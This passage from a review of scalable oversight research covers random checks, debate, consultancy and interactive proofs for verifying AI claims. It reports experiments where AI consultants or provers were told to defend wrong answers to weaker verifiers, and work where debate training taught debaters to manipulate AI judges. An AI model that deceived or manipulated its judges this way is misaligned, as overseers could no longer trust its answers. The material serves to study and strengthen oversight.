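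A longer review has a second drawback if the judge's total effort is limited, because each check gets less effort. In a version of the example where reliability depends on effort, the longest acceptable review grows from four checks to ten as the total effort rises from 20 units to 180, while the shortest stays at two. The formula linking effort to reliability is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to measurements of people.

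### Five random checks or one full multiplication

Splitting up a review can still help a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose an AI multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices and a person has to check the product. The person can redo the whole multiplication or use Freivalds' test, in which each random column exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The goal is to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones.

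The model gives each task a cognitive load, which stands for how much a person has to read and keep in mind, and reliability falls exponentially as the load rises. Zhang and colleagues assume a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each random check. The total effort is the same in each case, and an honest AI answers each random check adequately 99% of the time. The model then gives the following bounds:

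| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |
| One full multiplication, with half the load | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

A person who did the full multiplication without mistakes would catch every wrong product. But in the model, the person has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake, and there is no second check to catch what they missed. Each random check is much weaker, but a wrong product is accepted only if it passes all five.

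The result depends on the assumed loads. When the load of the full multiplication is halved, as in the last row, it does better than the five random checks on true claims and about as well on false ones.

The original assumption about load may be wrong. The full multiplication takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, a third more than the 11,700 in the five random checks together, but its assumed load is more than three times as large. If load were proportional to the amount of arithmetic, the full multiplication would easily meet both targets. A person's load may depend on other things, such as how many intermediate results they have to keep track of, but that would have to be measured.

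### A schedule that needs too many checks

The conference schedule is the opposite case, where random checks are too weak to be worth the effort. The 332 passed checks mentioned earlier are necessary because an organiser who gets nine checks in ten right has only a 0.9% chance per draw of exposing a single conflict.

An organiser with time for only 20 checks can never reach the threshold and has to reject every schedule. Even with unlimited time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is 0.9^332, less than one in a quadrillion. To accept 80% of good schedules, the organiser would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 1,300 checks.

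Part of the problem is that a single failed check ends the review. An organiser could look again at every failed check and reject the schedule only if a check fails twice. This hardly helps someone who makes mistakes 10% of the time, but it helps a lot at 1%. At that rate, an organiser who doesn't take second looks needs 302 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is only 5%. Second looks raise the number of passes to 305 and the guaranteed chance to 97%, provided mistakes in the two looks are independent.

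### Mixing random and chosen questions

An organiser who notices that a speaker appears in both the keynote and a panel will want to ask about that speaker instead of waiting for a random draw. Zhang and colleagues allow this. In each round, the organiser checks a random requirement with a probability fixed beforehand, say 20%, and otherwise asks whatever seems most useful.

The random part exposes a single conflict with probability 0.9 × 0.2/100, or 0.18% per round. Each passed check therefore multiplies the evidence value by only about 1.0018, so it takes 1,663 of them to reach 20.

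The calculation assumes that the chosen questions expose nothing, because the AI influences which ones the organiser asks. A dishonest AI could draw attention to sessions that look suspicious but are fine, and the organiser might use every chosen question on them. The organiser may still find a conflict with these questions, and would then reject the schedule. But before the calculation could count on them, someone would have to prove a separate lower bound on how often they expose a false claim, whatever the AI does.

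The mixture needs fewer checks when each random check is more likely to catch an error. In Freivalds' test, a judge who makes no mistakes needs five random columns to bring the risk of missing an error below 5%. If only a fifth of the columns are random, the judge needs 29 columns in total.

### Dividing the work and talking to the AI

The five matrix checks have an advantage because they divide the work into smaller pieces. This advantage does not depend on a conversation, since the judge can apply Freivalds' test to a finished matrix product without asking the AI anything. Zhang and colleagues stress that their analysis does not settle whether dialogue is better than a static display of the same evidence.

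They propose a study with human reviewers to separate the two effects. It would compare three ways of reviewing the same claims:

1. The reviewer checks the whole claim at once.
2. The reviewer makes smaller checks, using a fixed and indexed collection of evidence.
3. The reviewer makes the same smaller checks but has to ask for the evidence.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of dividing the work, and comparing the last two would show the effect of asking questions. All the groups would have the same records, tools and total time, including time for choosing questions and looking for evidence. The researchers would randomly assign people at each level of expertise to the groups, then measure how many false claims they accept and true claims they reject as the number of rounds grows. Nobody appears to have run this study yet, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations used AI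 judges.

### How well people check single steps

The closest early experiment on divided reviews comes from the research organisation Ought. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues tested factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Other people each rated how likely one step was to be valid, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

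There were 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments of about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were correct. With one-step versions of the same arguments, 65% were correct. This difference is too small to show that dividing the arguments into more steps helped.

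The product formula predicts the low acceptance of true claims. If steps fail independently, a method that wrongly rejects about one valid step in five will accept only about 40% of true claims with four steps.

These results are also fragile. The researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the ratings, and judges disagreed widely about the same step. Combining the ratings differently lowered the share of correct verdicts to 55%. At a more lenient setting, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

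Dividing an argument can also remove context that a judge needs. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults. No short quotation could show this, because the evidence was scattered through the review. In the terms of the theory, the judges may have carried out their check correctly, but the check was poor at exposing the false claim.

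Later work on fact-checking supports the idea that dividing a question helps only if the verdicts on its parts are good. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved the final verdict when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. When the labels were noisy and the evidence was less specific, splitting could make no difference or make the final verdict worse.

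The way a program displays the steps also affects how well people check them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check AI solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students saw ordinary text, while others saw the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram, with buttons for moving through it. They could not ask the AI questions. Students gave the correct verdict 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 85.6% of the time with the diagram. They correctly located 66.1% of errors with the text and 85.2% with the diagram.

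The second comparison is more informative, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, and a student who called every solution wrong would have got 90% of the verdicts right. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment also provides little evidence of how often people reject correct work. But it shows that better presentation can improve checking without any dialogue, so a fair test should compare dialogue with a well-designed static display. Even a reliability of 85% would be low for a review that ends at the first failure, since five checks in a row would all be correct only 44% of the time.

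Better presentation does not always make a judge more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an AI agent that uses a web browser. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

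In an earlier test by the same researchers, the agent reported in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The reviewer believed this, although the cart contained only two. The schedule check avoids this mistake by requiring the organiser to compare the AI's answer with the original records.

### Reliability that changes during a review

The theory needs a value of c that holds in every round, so an average over many people and tasks is not enough. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show in *Looks Fine to Me* how misleading an average can be. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic tests, and the programmers knew these tests covered only basic functions.

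The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed.

The preceding task also seemed to matter. They fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single success can make people less careful. A long series of passed checks may then make people less reliable as judges, so that each pass is weaker evidence that the work is correct.

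Research on visual search supports the same conclusion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which people miss about 10% of targets when targets are common but 30–40% or more when they are rare. This happens mainly because people want stronger evidence before they report a rare target, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern.

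If document reviewers behave this way, they will mostly err by passing claims they should reject. The product formula is too pessimistic about true claims, because a careless judge tends to pass them anyway. But a careless judge is also more likely to accept false claims. Suppose the conference organiser assumes a reliability of 90% but overlooks 35% of the conflicts that come up. After 332 passed checks, the risk of accepting a faulty schedule is about 11% instead of 5%.

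Planting known errors can reduce this problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for the letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained one and told them afterwards where it was. False alarms stayed rare. But when there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly on the kind the researchers had planted more often.

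*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it still notices them. This could also be used to estimate c, but confirming a high value takes many planted errors. For the five matrix checks, c has to be at least about 98.9%. To establish this with 95% confidence, a judge would have to catch 271 planted errors in a row, and the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

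*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a program that sends an agent's risky actions to a human judge for approval. In the model, each request tires the judge and makes automatic approval more likely, so sending more actions for approval can make the system less safe. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it suggests that an overseer should treat attention as limited and reserve it for the checks that reveal the most.

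### Mistakes in unknown places

A measured error rate can mislead even when the judge isn't tired. Training can leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers overlook, as in the earlier example of subtle errors, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same when AI agents do alignment research. The relevant value of c is then the one for these mistakes, and it may be far below the average.

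UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead assumes that a person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

The proposed remedy is a debate in which one AI, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of questions with any others. If both AIs play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives these replacements, so it would also survive the human's real mistakes. To keep Bob from changing which answers he replaces, the protocol saves a copy of him at the start and asks that copy about each question. It also uses random sampling to check that the copy does not replace too many answers.

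A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a lawyer acting as judge is wrong about 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary work. Out of a million such questions, the lawyer would get 10,000 wrong, and a debate may use only 50. If training leads the AIs towards unusual questions, all 50 could come from those 10,000, and the lawyer would get every one wrong.

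## Experiments with judges who can ask questions

To measure what questions add, an experiment has to give two groups of judges the same material and let only one group ask questions. Few experiments do this, and most instead compare debate with consultancy, which differ in the number of AIs and often in who may ask questions. These comparisons still show how well judges do when they question a single AI that may be lying.

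### Questioning people who know the story

In the earliest of these experiments, people took the place of the AI. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge never saw the story and had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. In a debate, two people argued for opposite answers. A consultancy had only one person, who argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debaters and consultants could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine.

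In both debate and consultancy, the judge could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. This difference measures the value of an opponent, not of questions, because judges could ask questions in both formats.

The consultancies show how hard it is to get the truth out of a skilled liar by asking. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Each round of consultancy gave the judge about 0.01 bits of information about the right answer, compared with 0.09 in debate. (Going from an even chance to certainty would be one bit.)

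When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges did better against lies. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence of how questioning would work against a more capable AI.

### The same debate with and without questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested questioning most directly. They used the same kind of story, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. For each argument it wrote 16 versions, and a second AI picked the most persuasive one. The researchers collected 953 verdicts from 21 people on 47 questions, in four formats:

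| Format | Who asks questions | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | The same person | A person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | The same person | A person |

Each session had three rounds, so judges could ask questions twice and get a reply each time. Judges who questioned the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished debate. Across both debate formats, judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancies.

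With about 240 verdicts per format, the test could have missed a benefit of up to six percentage points by chance. The actual figure is higher, because verdicts by the same person or on the same question are not independent.

A likely reason for the result is that debaters already have an incentive to point out what their opponents leave out. Wrong verdicts in debates most often happened because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which better ones to ask for.

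With a lone consultant, the judge's questions are the only way to bring out missing evidence, so they should matter more. The experiment didn't test this, because every consultancy included questions. It did compare a person's questions with GPT-4-Turbo's and found no significant difference. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence from the dishonest consultant. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. The engineer has the same problem when a critic finds nothing wrong with the dam report.

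Khan and colleagues also ran the formats with AI judges on 400 questions. When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, the AI judges became less accurate. In consultancies, however, accuracy rose as the number of rounds increased to six. The researchers suggest that an AI judge becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant as questioning continues. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but the drop was larger for dishonest ones.

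This is the best evidence in these experiments that questioning a single AI helps. But each extra round added both a question and another argument from the consultant, so either could explain the improvement. The AI judges' accuracy also fell as the consultants became more persuasive, so asking questions did not protect the judges from better liars.

### People who start with an opinion

In the experiments with stories, judges had no reason to prefer either answer at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. The 68 judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half shared the mainstream scientific view and half were sceptical of it. Each judge gave an answer, talked to one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and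 answered again.

Judges could ask questions in both the 448 debates and the 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. As in the earlier study with human debaters, this comparison measures the value of having an opponent.

The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often judges in the consultancies accepted right and wrong answers after asking questions. Each entry is the share of sessions in which the judge ended up with the consultant's answer.

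| Judge's first answer | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 90% of 135 | 81% of 90 |
| Opposite to the consultant's | 75% of 83 | 51% of 140 |
| All sessions | 84% of 218 | 63% of 230 |

Judges who could question GPT-4o accepted 84% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. As a proof system, this had fairly good completeness but poor soundness, even against a single AI that nobody had trained to deceive these judges. Asking more questions would not reliably lower the 63%, because the chance that a question would expose a wrong answer was unknown.

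*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten technologies that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

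Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debates were finished transcripts that people could not interrupt, while the consultancy format included questions to the consultant. People therefore learned more from reading a debate between two AIs than from a format with questions and only one AI.

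The evidence for this comparison is weaker than the two changes in accuracy suggest. The percentages come from groups of about 92 and 80 people, and the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The final accuracies differ by nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The study also varies two things at once, because the format with questions has no opponent.

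### AI judges and the value of one critique

AI judges are cheap enough that researchers can test many tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and equally strong or weaker models judged. The judges could ask questions in consultancy but not in debate, yet debate led to more accurate verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues left out debates with questions because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from them.

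They also cut both formats from three turns to one and found no significant effect. With one turn the consultant cannot reply to a question, so this nearly compares consultancy with and without questioning. But it also removes two turns of argument, so harm from the extra persuasion could have cancelled out a benefit from the questions.

In another comparison, Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to ordinary use of an AI. The consultant convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training an AI on such verdicts could reinforce its mistakes.

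*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to testing the single written critique. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic of the same strength writes whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Unlike in the experiments with stories, nothing is hidden from the judge, which sees the whole problem and the solution. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairs of models.

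For three of the five pairs, the judge's verdicts were clearly better when it heard a critic as well as the author. The score, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, rose by 7 to 16 points. For the other two pairs, it didn't change. Further rounds of argument didn't improve the verdicts for any pair. For the three pairs that benefited from a critic, judges who saw only the opening critique reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. In preliminary runs with one model, letting the judge ask questions also had no significant effect on accuracy.

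For the critique to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic wrote, as a verifier must check a certificate. Where the critique didn't help, the judges often just summarised it. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

These results favour a single critique over a long exchange, at least for an AI judge on tasks with a definite answer. But nobody instructed the critics to collude with the author or keep quiet about errors, so the experiment measures the value of an honest critique.

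### AI verifiers that challenge an AI

Zhang and colleagues tested follow-up questions with AI models as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The verifier, usually a weaker model, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the part that looks weakest. The prover can then add support or change its answer. The researchers recorded which of the prover's original answers the verifier accepted.

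The experiments used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many subjects. The gap in the table is the accuracy of answers accepted unchanged minus the accuracy of all other answers, in percentage points. The last two columns show how the verifier treated the prover's first answers.

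| Test | Prover and verifier | Gap | Right first answers accepted unchanged | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | +42.4 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | +34.8 | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +6.6 | 57.4% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | −7.1 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
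| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +27.9 | 73.5% | 36.9% |

The last two columns show how strongly an acceptance supports an answer. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted right answers 4.5 times as often as wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that the answer was right by 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that the answer was right. The negative gap between these two acceptance rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +0.1, but even at the top of that interval, acceptance would give the overseer almost no evidence.

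Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims on the harder questions, and so challenges only the parts it partly understands. An engineer who questions an AI about an unfamiliar method could make the same mistake. The AI may answer correctly on every point the engineer knows enough to ask about, while the error lies elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.6 lie. They gave it the right answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds. Haiku wasn't told about this and accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. In a second run, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

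Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 7 of 47. Sonnet lied about all the questions, including easy ones, but its honest mistakes were probably concentrated on difficult questions, where Haiku was also more likely to be wrong. The difference therefore doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch than mistakes. Kenton and colleagues offer the same explanation for a similar pattern among their consultants.

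The rates of 6.1% and 9.1% apply to only two instructions given to one model, so they are not soundness bounds. An AI rewarded for fooling Haiku might learn to fool it much more often.

The simulations do not isolate the effect of questioning either. Every verifier could issue challenges or accept an answer without issuing any. Haiku might have recognised the same wrong answers from the first reply alone. The verifier also chose what to challenge, so the experiment provides no evidence about random checks.

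### Right answers that do not survive questioning

Challenges can also reduce completeness, because an honest AI may abandon a right answer that it could have defended. If each challenge independently has a 3% chance of making the AI give up a right answer, it keeps that answer through 12 challenges only 69% of the time.

An overseer who treats every changed answer as a failed check, as they would a withdrawal after a random draw, will reject more true claims.

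In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, many right first answers were lost, either because the verifier rejected them or because the prover changed them. On GPQA Diamond, this happened to between 33% and 46% of the right first answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 75% for Sonnet and Haiku and 27% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

The published figures also allow a comparison of how many answers were right before and after the exchange:

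| Test | Prover | Right at the start | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198) | Sonnet 4.6 | 151 | 147 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | GPT-5.4 | 153 | 154 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 190 | 187 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (513) | Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 103 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (513) | GPT-5.5 | 215 | 234 |

Sonnet therefore lost at least four right answers on GPQA Diamond. It may have lost more, because any wrong answers it corrected would offset further losses. On the harder test, challenges led to more corrections than losses. Challenges hardly improved the provers' answers on GPQA Diamond, so any benefit there came from helping the verifier decide which answers to trust.

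AI judges can also change their answers when other judges disagree. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges right or wrong beliefs about a technology, showed them a debate, and had them discuss it in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of models from different companies, minority judges gave up right answers in 11.1% of cases and wrong ones in 27.8%.

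When three copies had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels where most judges had started with the right belief. The judges were under pressure from each other, not from an overseer's questions, but the result shows that an AI may abandon an answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. An overseer can treat a change of mind as evidence that the original answer was wrong only if the AI abandons wrong answers more often than right ones.

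People also gave up right answers. In 140 of the COVID-19 consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. By the end, about half of these judges had switched to the wrong answer.

### Agents that carry out formal protocols

Formal protocols avoid the problem of vague questions because a program acts as verifier and every check has a known error rate. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested whether AI agents can act as the prover in such protocols. They built 100 cases, including 36 in which the agent sends one certificate and 40 in which it answers questions over several rounds. The other 24 use practical systems for checking proofs and programs.

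In one example, the test with secretly shuffled networks, the agents could write and run programs. Most cases were hard enough that the agents had to find a hidden structure in the problem to solve it in time. The table shows average results over three runs for two models.

| Type of proof | Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | 36 | 69% | 55% |
| Several rounds of questions | 40 | 53% | 23% |

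All the claims were true, so the experiment measured only completeness. It did not test soundness with false claims and relied instead on the protocols' proven error of at most 2^−23, or about one in eight million.

The problems with several rounds differ from those with a certificate, and some of the several-round problems have no known certificate. Their lower scores therefore do not show that answering questions is harder than writing a certificate. Isolating the effect of the rounds would require having the same agent prove the same claim both ways.

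The failures do show a practical drawback of interaction. The agent made mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools in 44% of Sol's failed runs with several rounds and 58% of Terra's. In eight cases for Sol and seven for Terra, the agent had found the right method but failed anyway. An honest AI can thus know how to prove a true claim and still fail to convince the verifier. Classical theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the prover follows the protocol perfectly.

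Training might reduce such failures. Zhang and colleagues describe self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues proposed in 2025. A developer specifies the verifier by hand and trains a model to convince it that each answer is correct. Soundness has to hold against every prover, so it comes from the verifier, not the training. Training can improve only how often the model proves its right answers, averaged over a particular set of inputs.

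Other researchers train the verifier as well. Hammond and Adam-Day's work on neural interactive proofs, also from 2025, is part of a line of research on when a game between a prover and a verifier converges to a valid proof system. A verifier that learns its checks from examples is harder to rely on than one with fixed checks, because it may have weaknesses that did not appear in training. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could check, which also made the solutions easier to check for people with limited time. Clearer certificates produced this gain without any questions from the judge.

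Training against a judge can also teach an AI to exploit that judge. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to manipulate the AI judge. Nearly all the experiments with judges described here used models that had not trained against their judge, so the reported error rates may be too low for an AI that has.

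### The missing comparisons

None of these studies compares people who question a lone AI with people who read the same AI's arguments but cannot ask questions. That comparison would show what follow-up questions add when the AI has no opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a suitable design, in which some participants get help from one AI that chooses its own answer, and others get the same help plus one intervention. A new study could use the right to ask questions as the intervention. Both groups would need the same total time, because asking questions and reading the replies takes time that a judge could spend on checking.

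The experiments with people also did not test random questioning, since the judges asked whatever they thought useful. A study could compare judges who choose their questions with judges who ask the same number of questions drawn at random. It could also compare putting the random questions to one AI that remembers the whole conversation with putting them to separate copies. So far, the evidence for cross-examination comes from theorems and from tests with programs as verifiers.

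The most important missing experiment would compare secret random checks with a single static critique, giving all judges equal time. Suppose each report makes 100 claims and a judge has time to check 20 of them against the sources. One group of judges receives a critique from another AI. For the other group, a program randomly picks 20 claims to check after the report is final. Some reports contain one planted error, some ten, and some none, so that the researchers can also count how often judges reject sound work.

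In theory, judges who check at random and recognise every error they check will find the error in 20% of reports with one error, and at least one error in 90% of reports with ten. A critique has to beat 20% to be the better choice for rare errors and 90% for common ones. The experiment should include critics that are weak or deliberately stay silent, because random checks are meant to protect the judge in those cases. It would also need more participants than most of the studies above, because reliably detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy takes about 290 independent verdicts per group.
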